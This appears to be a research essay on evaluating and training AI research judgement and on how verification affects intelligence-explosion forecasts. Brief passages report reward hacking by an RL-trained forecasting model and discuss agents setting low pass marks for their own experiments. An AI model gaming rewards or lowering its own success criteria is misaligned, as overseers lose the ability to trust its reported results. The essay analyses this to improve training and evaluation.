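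TasteVal and TASTE measure different parts of judgement against different standards. TasteVal gives the model a fixed problem and scores the outcome, while TASTE has the model choose the better proposed project and scores its agreement with human experts. A model with better judgement than the experts would score highly on TasteVal but could lose marks on TASTE for correctly disagreeing with them.

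TasteVal and TASTE also differ in how much feedback the model gets. In TasteVal, the model runs about two dozen experiments, so it can recover from a bad first idea by reading the results. In TASTE, it has to judge a project from a page of text before anyone has tried it. Choosing a large research project is more like TASTE, because the company may not learn for months whether the choice was good.

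This splits the first premise of the argument about AI research in two. Once somebody has chosen a problem and a score, a computer can measure how well a model designs experiments, and the best models are already very good at it. It is much less certain whether models can choose problems well, partly because experts are an unreliable standard. Models may score near chance on TASTE because they lack judgement, or because the labels contain too little judgement to detect.

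Kanke suggests a test that would bring the two closer together. An agent would get a fixed budget to divide among its own experiments, and could change its plans after the first results. Human researchers would get the same budget. This would show whether agents spend their budget on the experiments that turn out well, and whether people do any better. But the test would still need a trusted way to compare the value of different discoveries, such as a cheaper training method and a new way to detect deception.

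## Can research judgement be trained without a clean verifier?

Training a model takes far more graded examples than testing one. TASTE has 92 labelled pairs of proposals, while DeepSeek's model learned from about 5.3 million graded attempts. To train research judgement, a company needs a way to grade many examples of it, even if the grades are much less reliable than a proof checker's. Researchers have tried grading with rubrics, models of what other researchers value, and forecasts that experiments can prove wrong. A company could also grade each choice of research problem by waiting to see what it led to.

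### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading one particular task. If one model writes the rubric and another applies it, people don't have to grade anything. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, used this method to train Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter agent that repeats published experiments. It works as follows:

1. A model blacks out one results figure in a well-known paper. The researchers made 310 such tasks from 100 papers and checked each by hand.
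2. Faraday reads the rest of the paper and tries to reproduce the figure. It has an hour and one-seventh of a high-end chip, so it often has to design a smaller experiment that still tests the paper's claim.
3. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for the task without seeing the missing figure.
4. GPT-5.5 acts as the judge. It sees the rubric, the original figure, Faraday's code and a full record of the work. It scores how well the new figure matches, whether the results support the claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well Faraday used its computing budget, and whether it was honest.
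5. The average score becomes the reward for RL.

Faraday hands most of the coding to GPT-5.5, so comparing it with GPT-5.5 working alone shows roughly what Faraday's direction adds. Faraday beat both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, but it had trained on those tasks. It beat both on 60% of the 68 held-out tasks, which came from papers that apply AI to other sciences. If the three agents were equally good, each would come first on about a third of the tasks. Falck and colleagues also had a model rewrite GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times, but this barely narrowed the gap.

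Some of what Faraday learned looks like judgement. In one task, a small network kept failing to train, and the coding tool tried to set it up by hand. Faraday stopped the tool and got the training to work. In another, Faraday repeated each measurement five times and reported the spread, while GPT-5.5's best attempt took each measurement once. These examples come from the tasks where Faraday's lead was largest.

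The judge used to train Faraday also produced these scores, so their reliability depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. Falck and colleagues asked 19 experts to rank attempts at ten tasks, chosen because the rubric judge disagreed on them with a simpler judge that used one prompt for every task. The figures below are their rank correlations, converted into the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order.

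| Comparison | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|
| Rubric judge with itself, judging twice | 83% |
| One expert with another | 65% |
| Rubric judge with an expert | 60% |
| Simpler judge with an expert | 58% |

Where the two judges disagreed, the experts sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which could be chance (p = 0.109). If one attempt in each pair really is better, and the experts' and the judge's mistakes are independent, then a single expert picks the better attempt about 77% of the time and the rubric judge about 67%. A model can still learn something from a judge like that, because RL tolerates random errors. But training reinforces consistent errors, and most of the judge's errors are probably consistent. It agrees with itself on 83% of pairs, compared with the roughly 56% expected if its errors were random.

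A second study gave the judge more support. In 41 comparisons where the judge put Faraday well ahead of both rivals, experts also ranked Faraday first 71% of the time. Falck and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether experts prefer Faraday on average.

Their judge also estimated how much each step contributed to the result, which a pass-or-fail verdict can't do, and training gave more weight to the important steps. Without this weighting, a late stage of training collapsed after about 50 steps. So a grading model can partly solve the problem of a good design getting the blame for one bad line of analysis.

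Replication is much easier to grade than new research. Somebody has already chosen the problem and stated the claim, and the original figure shows the judge roughly what a correct result looks like. Falck and colleagues also picked respected papers, whose results probably hold up. A builder of ReplicationBench, a similar benchmark, explains in *candid thoughts on ReplicationBench* that the team went further and chose papers whose main result was an exact value. In new research, the judge has no original figure to compare with and must decide whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug.

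Falck and colleagues estimate that three leading conferences could provide 36,000 replication tasks a year. Some of the published results will be wrong, though, and in those cases the judge would have to reward an agent for reporting that it couldn't reproduce them.

Models can also use rubrics to grade plans for new work. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a model extract a research goal and ten grading criteria from each of thousands of papers. They then trained a model to write plans that met the criteria, with a frozen copy of the original model as the grader. Experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the machine-learning goals. However, nobody carried out the plans, and because the criteria came from what each paper's researchers had done, a better plan that used a different approach could lose marks.

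### Models of what researchers value

Rubrics grade work on a problem that somebody has already chosen. To train a model to choose problems, a company could build a reward model that predicts which of two ideas people prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. Expert choices would be the natural data for the reward model, but they are scarce and often contradict each other. Citations could be used instead, since they are plentiful.

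*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, where one paper had many more citations than the other. It used RL to train models to pick the more-cited paper from the titles and abstracts. A 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, about level with GPT-5.4. The model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. It also became better at predicting peer reviewers' scores, which it had never trained on.

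Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of this judge to train a model that proposes research ideas. The model reads a paper and writes several follow-up ideas, and the judge compares every pair:

reward for an idea = comparisons it wins / (number of ideas − 1)

After this training, a panel of three leading language models preferred the new ideas to the original model's ideas 81.5% of the time. When the judge used in training was an ordinary model with no citation training, the figure was 73.0%. Since 50% would mean no improvement, training with the ordinary judge produced almost three-quarters as much gain. Much of the gain may therefore come from the model learning to write ideas that language models like.

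Nobody ran any of these ideas either, and ideas can look better on paper than in practice. Kanke describes earlier research where experts rated AI-written ideas as more novel than human ones, but the AI ideas lost their advantage once researchers carried them out. Untrained models are also poor at judging proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned conference submissions into 1,099 proposals labelled with reviewers' soundness scores. According to Kanke's summary, it found that models are strongly biased towards approval, so a model used as a verifier would have a high false positive rate.

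The deeper risk is that a reward model trained on citations learns which papers are popular rather than which ideas are good. Citations depend partly on the quality of the idea, but also on how many people work on the topic and how famous the researchers are. Tong and colleagues tested for this with pairs of papers linked to the same researcher, and with pairs on closely matched topics. Their models still improved by 8 to 12 points, so they had learned more than which names and topics are popular. But the training also made the models better at predicting which papers would attract attention online, so a model could still be learning what gets noticed rather than what is true or useful.

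*TastyBench*, an early-stage test, scores models on predicting how quickly papers gather citations, but warns that citations are probably a flawed proxy. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, use the next steps that researchers recommend in their own papers, but do not treat those choices as objectively correct. Zhong and colleagues note that an idea the field never pursued could still be valuable.

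Repeated training would make this worse. Yi and colleagues showed that a model trained repeatedly on filtered output drifts towards its verifier's judgements. Here, those judgements would be the field's preferences when the training data ended. If many researchers then used such models to choose their projects, the next round of citations would partly reflect the preferences learned by the models.

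### Forecasting results

Whether an idea will work is easier to grade than whether it matters. If a model forecasts an experiment's result before the experiment runs, we can grade the forecast against the result without an expert or a rubric. Predicting which ideas will work is an important part of research judgement. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) say in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* that even experts need substantial experience to learn to do this.

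The scoring rule should make it pay to be honest, and the Brier score does. If an experiment's true chance of success is p and the model's forecast is q, then:

expected Brier score = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Lower scores are better. The first term is zero only when the model's forecast equals the true probability. The second is noise that no forecaster can remove. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average and an overconfident forecast of 90% scores 0.25. Because the difference is only 0.04, it takes many experiments to tell a good forecaster from an overconfident one.

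TasteVal's forecasting test on 1,173 experiments has a similar floor, since even a perfect forecaster would have an error of 0.21. Jaffe and Sherburn measured this floor by repeating 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds. The real floor is somewhat higher, because the repeats didn't account for differences in how a coding agent might carry out the same instructions.

The simple rule of always predicting the best score so far has an error of 0.56, slightly better than the 0.61 from repeating the last score. The best models have closed a little over 40% of the gap between 0.56 and the floor, so they still have a lot of room to improve.

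Jaffe and Sherburn didn't train models on these forecasts, but *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* shows that such training can work. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of ideas with known results, and it then picked the better idea in 77.1% of new pairs. GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025, scored 61.1%. A version trained with RLVR to explain its choices as well reached 71.35%. With RL alone, the model hacked the reward, so the researchers first had to fine-tune it on examples of good reasoning. The ideas came from public leaderboards, which leave out most failed ideas.

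Better forecasts also save computing power. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had a model predict which of a research agent's ideas were worth running. The agent's average score on a set of research tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the predictor could run small pilot experiments first.

Some kinds of forecasting are harder to learn than others. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested forecasts of how single runs would progress. Across all its data sources, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 did better than assuming the last value would stay the same. Giving Sol the full context of the run as well as the curve of past scores raised its error by 27%.

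Each new verdict requires an experiment. Kanke's small experiments cost about $3 each, including proposing them, so $1 million would buy roughly 330,000 verdicts. The same money would pay for only seven training runs of an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. One result can be used to grade any number of forecasts, but grading more forecasts against the same result adds no new information about the world.

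A company can avoid most of the extra cost by collecting forecasts for experiments it was going to run anyway. That limits what the model learns, because the company never sees the results of the experiments it rejected. If it wrongly dismisses a whole class of ideas, the model will get no data that could correct the mistake.

Another problem is that if the model chooses the experiments itself, a reward for passing would teach it to set low pass marks. In Kanke's study, where models set their own pass marks, four agents tested the same idea on one paper, and reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three of the agents had required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had required 8 and failed.

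Rewarding models for accurate forecasts could teach them to propose obvious experiments, because their results are easier to predict. In the formula above, the noise term is 0.25 for an experiment with a 50% chance of success but only 0.01 for one with a 99% chance. A company could instead reward a model only for forecasting better than a fresh copy of itself, but Kanke's agents showed no such measurable advantage. It could also reward a model for proposing experiments that are hard to predict, but then the noisiest experiments would score well. The safest approach is probably to have someone else choose the experiments, but then the training covers forecasting and not the choice of what to test.

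### Waiting to see what a choice led to

The most direct way to grade a choice of problem is to wait and see what comes of it, but this produces very few grades.

Suppose a company has 100 research teams and each project takes six months. The company then gets 200 verdicts a year on whether a project succeeded. DeepSeek's model got 512 verdicts in a single training step, and these teams would need more than two and a half years to produce that many. If 10% of projects succeed, each verdict carries at most 0.47 bits of information, so a year of projects yields at most about 94 bits.

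It would also be hard to tell whether the training had worked. If a better model raised the success rate from 10% to 15%, the company would need about 680 projects chosen by each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. At 200 projects a year across both models, that would take nearly seven years. The leading models' compute multiplier on TasteVal has been doubling every three months, so the model would be well out of date by the time the company had its first result.

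Six months may also be too short. Tong and colleagues note that some papers get few citations at first and become highly influential later. Falck and colleagues argue that almost none of the work behind truly great inventions was done with those inventions in mind. Anyone judging that work by a deadline would have counted much of it as a failure.

Even a clear result doesn't show whether a team chose the right project. Suppose a team picks project A over project B, and A cuts the cost of training by 5%. A was a good choice if B would have failed and a bad one if B would have cut the cost by 20%, but the team sees the same 5% cut in both cases.

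This breaks DeepSeek's method, which compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same question. If a company pursues only one project, the group average is that project's own reward, so the difference is always zero. The company could compare the project with unrelated ones, but the comparison would partly measure which problems were easy and which teams were strong. Companies also tend to give their favorite projects the best people and the most chips, which makes those choices look better than they were.

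Kanke avoided this by attempting every proposed experiment, which was possible because each one needed at most 45 minutes on one chip. For six-month projects, a company could instead pick one at random whenever a model rated two as nearly equal. If the model's judgement was good, its first choices would do better on average than its second choices, even though the company never ran both projects in a pair. Picking at random removes the bias, but this method still needs hundreds of projects.

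There is also little data to learn from. Kanke cites a METR assessment from early 2026 that found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. The companies have records of human choices, but nobody knows what the rejected projects would have produced.

### What each method can reach

| Method | Designing experiments | Interpreting results | Choosing problems |
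|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics | Well, if a published paper provides the standard | Partly, since a judge can check claims against the evidence | Not at all, because the task includes the problem |
| Models of what researchers value | Little, because titles and abstracts leave out most of the design | Little | Partly, but with a bias towards what the field already rewards |
| Forecasting | Well, where experiments are cheap | Partly, since good forecasts depend on learning from earlier results | Only by ruling out projects that are unlikely to work |
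| Delayed outcomes | Too slow | Too slow | Directly, but with few verdicts and no comparison |

A company could therefore train much of the judgement that research needs after someone has chosen a problem, although its data would be noisier than for code. None of these methods provides many trustworthy verdicts on whether a problem is worth solving. They are weakest on problems the field has ignored, which have no citations, published papers to build a rubric from, or results to learn from.

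Delayed outcomes could still help audit a model trained with the faster methods. If the new model's choices succeeded 30% of the time instead of 10%, about 60 projects chosen by each model would be enough to show the difference, and the 100 teams could finish those within a year. A smaller improvement or a slow drift towards fashionable problems could easily go unnoticed.

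## How much would cheap checking change forecasts of AI improving AI?

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion depend heavily on how quickly the loop of AI improving AI speeds up. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates that once AI has fully automated AI research, software efficiency must double roughly five times before the pace of progress doubles, though he thinks the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

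That estimate ignores the time it takes to train each new model. To double the overall pace, a company also has to halve its training time. Davidson assumes it does this by using one doubling of software efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computing, instead of a better model with the same amount. Software efficiency then has to double six times instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining adds proportionally more delay to the fastest forecasts. In an aggressive forecast where one doubling would be enough, it raises the number to two.

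The delay is longer if automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. Davidson also simulated an explosion that begins with software already improving about ten times as fast as today. Retraining made the explosion last about three times as long if the first training run took 100 days, and about twice as long if that run took 30 days.

### Where the data went

Davidson's model has steps for improving software and for retraining, but no separate term for data, which is normal. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden define software as every source of AI progress except computing power, so better data counts as better software. They say they don't model how AI would improve software, for instance by generating synthetic data or designing new algorithms.

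A more recent forecast also leaves out data. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Clark and Davidson. In the calculation, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before. For simplicity, they ignore possible bottlenecks from computing and data, but they discuss both elsewhere in the paper.

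A forecaster might have two good reasons to leave data out. Data might never be scarce enough to slow research down, or better data might be another kind of software improvement, which research will keep producing about as readily as it has in the past. Cheap checking would support both reasons. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents can quickly test changes to AI systems and identify the ones that speed up their own progress, but they say the key question is how widely this way of learning generalises.

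### Davidson's case

Davidson addressed data directly in his September 2026 Forethought essay, which considers three ways it could slow an explosion.

He isn't worried about the quantity of data. Software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, so an explosion driven by software doesn't need an ever larger training set. A company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't train on ever more data anyway, and its experiments can reuse the same data.

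Davidson expects data quality to be a bigger problem. Companies now improve their data by filtering human text, paying experts for demonstrations and building RL environments out of software that people wrote. These methods all rely on human skill, and they stop helping once a model is better than the best experts. After that, AI has to construct better data than any that exists, for example by thinking about a problem for a very long time and training on the result. Davidson thinks this will be harder but possible, because setting difficult problems and verifying the answers is easier than solving the problems. This part of his case depends on cheap checking.

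The third problem is that new techniques start out with no human writing about them. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials and pieces of code. If AI invents a replacement, it will have no such material to learn from. A few AI-written papers wouldn't be enough, because models need far more examples than people do to learn something new. AI might therefore match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind them on the ones it invents. It could write a large and varied set of examples itself, but this would take time and computing. Davidson calls this extra time and computing a "paradigm tax".

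He expects these slowdowns to be fairly minor, and would be surprised if they made the explosion take more than twice as long. In Forethought's newsletter version of the essay, he gives an example in which AI would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. With a data bottleneck, those steps might take 6 and 1.5 months, so progress would be slower but would still accelerate.

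The twofold limit is Davidson's judgement, not a measurement. His best evidence is that data in many areas has already been approaching the level of top experts. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, which he considers plausible, the effect of passing that level is probably small. Reed raised a different worry when he told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably be worse at inventing new paradigms. If he's right, AI would incur the paradigm tax less often, but only because it would make fewer of the discoveries that matter most.

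### How a growing handicap stops acceleration

Davidson's argument works if the handicap stays constant. Suppose the first step of progress takes 12 months and each later step takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. The total time for all the steps, however many there are, approaches:

total time = first step / (1 − ratio) = 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

If a data bottleneck makes every step 50% longer, the first step takes 18 months and all the steps together take 90 months. Progress still accelerates, because each step takes 0.8 times as long as the one before.

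But suppose the handicap also grows by a factor of 1.3 with each step. The ratio is then 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, so every step takes longer than the last and progress slows down. In general, progress accelerates only if:

ratio without the handicap × growth of the handicap per step < 1

With a ratio of 0.8, progress keeps accelerating only if the handicap grows by less than 25% per step. Davidson's estimate of five doublings implies a stricter limit. Each doubling of software efficiency would take about 0.87 times as long as the last, so a handicap that grew by 15% per doubling would cancel the acceleration. At that rate, after ten doublings, software would be about 1,000 times as efficient and the handicap would have grown only fourfold.

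The next table applies a growing handicap to the calculation by Chan and colleagues. It shows how long AI progress would take to become ten times as fast.

| Growth of the handicap per doubling | Doublings needed | Months needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 17 |
| 10% | 13 | 25 |
| 20% | 26 | 48 |
| 30% | About 290 | About 510 |

The last row could never happen, because software would reach its limits first. In Forethought's 2025 paper, Davidson and Houlden guess that software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient after full automation, or about 20 to 53 doublings. A constant 50% handicap would delay the tenfold speed-up by about as much as a handicap that started at zero and grew by only 10% per doubling.

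A handicap could also grow for a while and then stop growing. In the 12-month example, if it grew by a factor of 1.3 for three steps and then stayed constant, the total would be about 105 months instead of 60, which is within Davidson's twofold limit. The paradigm tax might also shrink, because Davidson expects AI to eventually learn new techniques from far fewer examples.

As research advances, checking probably won't get much harder for proofs and automatic tests. A full-scale training run won't need more computing either, because the company has no more chips to give it. AI could also get better at writing tests and finding flaws in them.

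Checking could get much harder in experiments with noisy results, because the number of runs needed to detect an improvement rises with the inverse square of its size. If each improvement were 11% smaller than the last, each check would need about 26% more runs. That would be just enough to stop the acceleration in the 12-month example if checking were the only constraint. Adding this whole effect to existing estimates would double-count some of it, because those estimates are based on years when improvements were already getting harder to find and test.

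Models used as graders are more worrying. Once research is beyond the best human experts, people can't easily tell whether a grader's verdict is right, and they may have to wait for a long project to finish before they find out. Nobody has measured how quickly this problem grows. A forecaster can therefore accept Davidson's argument for code but doubt it for choosing research problems.

### How much past progress came from better data

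Davidson's argument also assumes that better data keeps coming, only more slowly. If a source of better data runs out completely, the effect is different.

Forecasters summarise the feedback loop with a number called r, the returns to research. Doubling the total research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. As Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain, researchers can estimate it from past growth rates:

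r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

If some of that past growth came from a source that can't continue, the estimate of r is too high. Davidson and Houlden's median for r is 1.2 after an adjustment for computing, and Chan and colleagues report central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from earlier research by Ho and Whitfill. An r of 1.2 would fall to 1 if nothing replaced the source of 17% of past progress, and an r of 1.9 would fall to 1 if nothing replaced the source of 47%.

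Davidson accepts this reasoning for compute. In the Forethought essay, he says that if software would have improved only half as fast without growth in training compute, we should halve the estimate of r, which could very plausibly block an explosion. He doesn't apply the reasoning to data, because he expects better data to become harder to make but not to run out.

It therefore matters how much past progress came from data, and where that data came from. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and that forecasts should have separate terms for computing, algorithms and data. This is mainly Millidge's judgement from experience.

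To test the idea, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model design and a public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models using different combinations of the two. They then measured how much less computing the newer versions needed to reach the same score on a set of fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. Because these gains multiply, they should be compared by their logarithms, which puts data's share of the total gain at about two-thirds.

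This is useful evidence because they could change the data while keeping the model design fixed. But their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, and Patel and Han think that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to also learn from lower-quality text. Better designs also made much larger training runs possible, an important benefit that their experiment leaves out. Together, the changes they tested improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, well below the usual estimate of about 3.

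*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives data a smaller role. It estimates from existing research that better datasets improved efficiency by at most a factor of three, but calls this figure highly uncertain. Its own experiments didn't test datasets. It accounts for a 3,360-fold total gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and attributes 88% of this (again using logarithms) to the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, taken together. These results don't necessarily conflict with Patel and Han's, because the transformer arrived before 2019 and data may have mattered more once everyone was using the same basic design.

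In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho concludes that both data and the growth of training runs were important, but that the numbers may not fully fit either explanation. His best guess is that software improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times.

Even if data's share is large, some of its sources are more likely to run out than others:

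- **Filtering human text.** Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested were selections from the same crawl of the web, and a company can select from a fixed stock only so many times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists removing duplicated text among the easy gains that AI research has already used up.
- **Copying a stronger model.** Ho describes a small language model called DistilBERT that kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. This can't help the strongest model.
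- **Human experts.** Their demonstrations help until the model is better than they are.
- **Self-generated data.** This can continue for as long as companies have tasks at the right difficulty and checks that work.

This is the main way that cheap checking matters to the forecasts. If self-generated data can replace the other sources, a forecast that leaves data out may be about right. If it replaces them only for code and maths, r is lower than past progress suggests. For example, suppose that two-thirds of past progress came from data and that a quarter of this has no replacement. An r of 1.2 would fall to 1.0, just low enough to stop the acceleration. (The two-thirds figure comes from small models, so this is only an illustration.)

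If better data accounts for a large share of AI progress, an explosion could also be more likely. Patel and Han report Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could have found many past dataset improvements by training models on different data and comparing the results. Epoch AI adds that progress from better data may depend less on ever larger training runs, so better RL environments might drive an explosion without many new chips. Even so, Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before studying the question, mainly because he expects computing power to be a strong bottleneck.

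### The work that checks don't reach

Even if r stays high for checkable work, the rest of research could hold it back. Suppose a share s of research time goes on checkable work, and AI makes that work k times as fast. If the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If 80% of the work becomes ten times as fast, the whole project becomes 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times as fast. If that 80% took no time at all, the project would be five times as fast, which is the limit.

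The formula assumes that extra checkable work can't make up for the missing judgement. That is sometimes too pessimistic. A team that can't tell which of ten ideas is best can try all ten if the experiments are small. Economists often use a formula called Cobb-Douglas for inputs that can partly replace each other, and here it would give a speed-up of k^s:

| Speed-up of the checkable 80% | Overall speed-up, no replacement | Overall speed-up, partial replacement |
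|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 40 |
| Unlimited | 5 | Unlimited |

Partial replacement is reasonable for small experiments but much less so for larger ones, because a company with a fixed number of chips can't try all ten ideas at full scale. The same issue arises with chips and researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that if neither can easily replace the other, effective research effort has an upper limit, however many AI researchers a company runs. The data don't settle which case is realistic. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill describe an estimate in which researchers and computing could replace each other, but the same analysis indicated that they could not once it accounted for some experiments having to be close to full scale.

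The speed-up also depends on whether the other 20% improves. If AI makes the checkable work ten times as fast and the rest twice as fast, the overall speed-up is 5.6 times. If it makes the checkable work instantaneous and leaves the rest alone, the company gets a speed-up of 5 times. So once coding is ten times as fast, doubling the speed of the work that needs judgement helps more than any further speed-up in coding.

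Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven improvement to cause "growth spurts". They suggest that AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models cheaper to run, and less in designing new architectures. Progress then surges until the slower part holds it back. For example, if two necessary processes use equal amounts of computing, eliminating the computing needed for one only doubles overall efficiency. Some kinds of work also have a natural limit. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

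They also estimate how close AI is to accelerating its own progress without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on this index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, though they think it has been rising.

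### Putting measured judgement into a forecast

Until recently, forecasters had to guess how quickly AI's research judgement would improve. TasteVal measures this by comparing how efficiently models and experts use experiments on a fixed problem. Jaffe and Sherburn put the measurement into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, to see how much the results would change.

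That model's forecasts are very sensitive to how quickly judgement improves. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its creators, had chosen settings in which judgement doubles with every 8 points or so on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On TasteVal, the leading models have doubled their compute multiplier every 4.6 points since December 2025. Replacing the 8 with 4.6 had a large effect:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's rate |
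|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "taste-only singularity" | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

In a taste-only singularity, better judgement is enough by itself to make each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the last.

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The extrapolations assume that the recent trend, which has lasted less than a year, will continue for years. They also assume that judgement improves as quickly in large-scale research as on tasks that use one chip and have fast, accurate scoring, and that the skills TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate as those it does.

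The measured rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's original setting. Before December 2025, the multiplier doubled only every 15.7 points, and a return to that rate would make the forecast slower than his.

The assumption about choosing problems matters most because it removes the uncheckable part of research from the forecast. If models learn to choose problems more slowly than they learn to design experiments, choosing problems will increasingly limit research as a whole. Hiding the score from the models seems to hold them back by a constant amount, so it would delay the predicted progress by only a few months.

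Jaffe and Sherburn also added their measurement to the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, who had left research judgement for later work. In a fully automated lab, better judgement would make the loop sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the benefit of more capable AI researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, this would happen only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. OpenAI probably spent more than that share on experiments in 2024. Ho and Whitfill estimate that 59% to 75% of its research budget went on computing and the rest on people, and most of that computing was probably for experiments because AI agents were doing little of the research.
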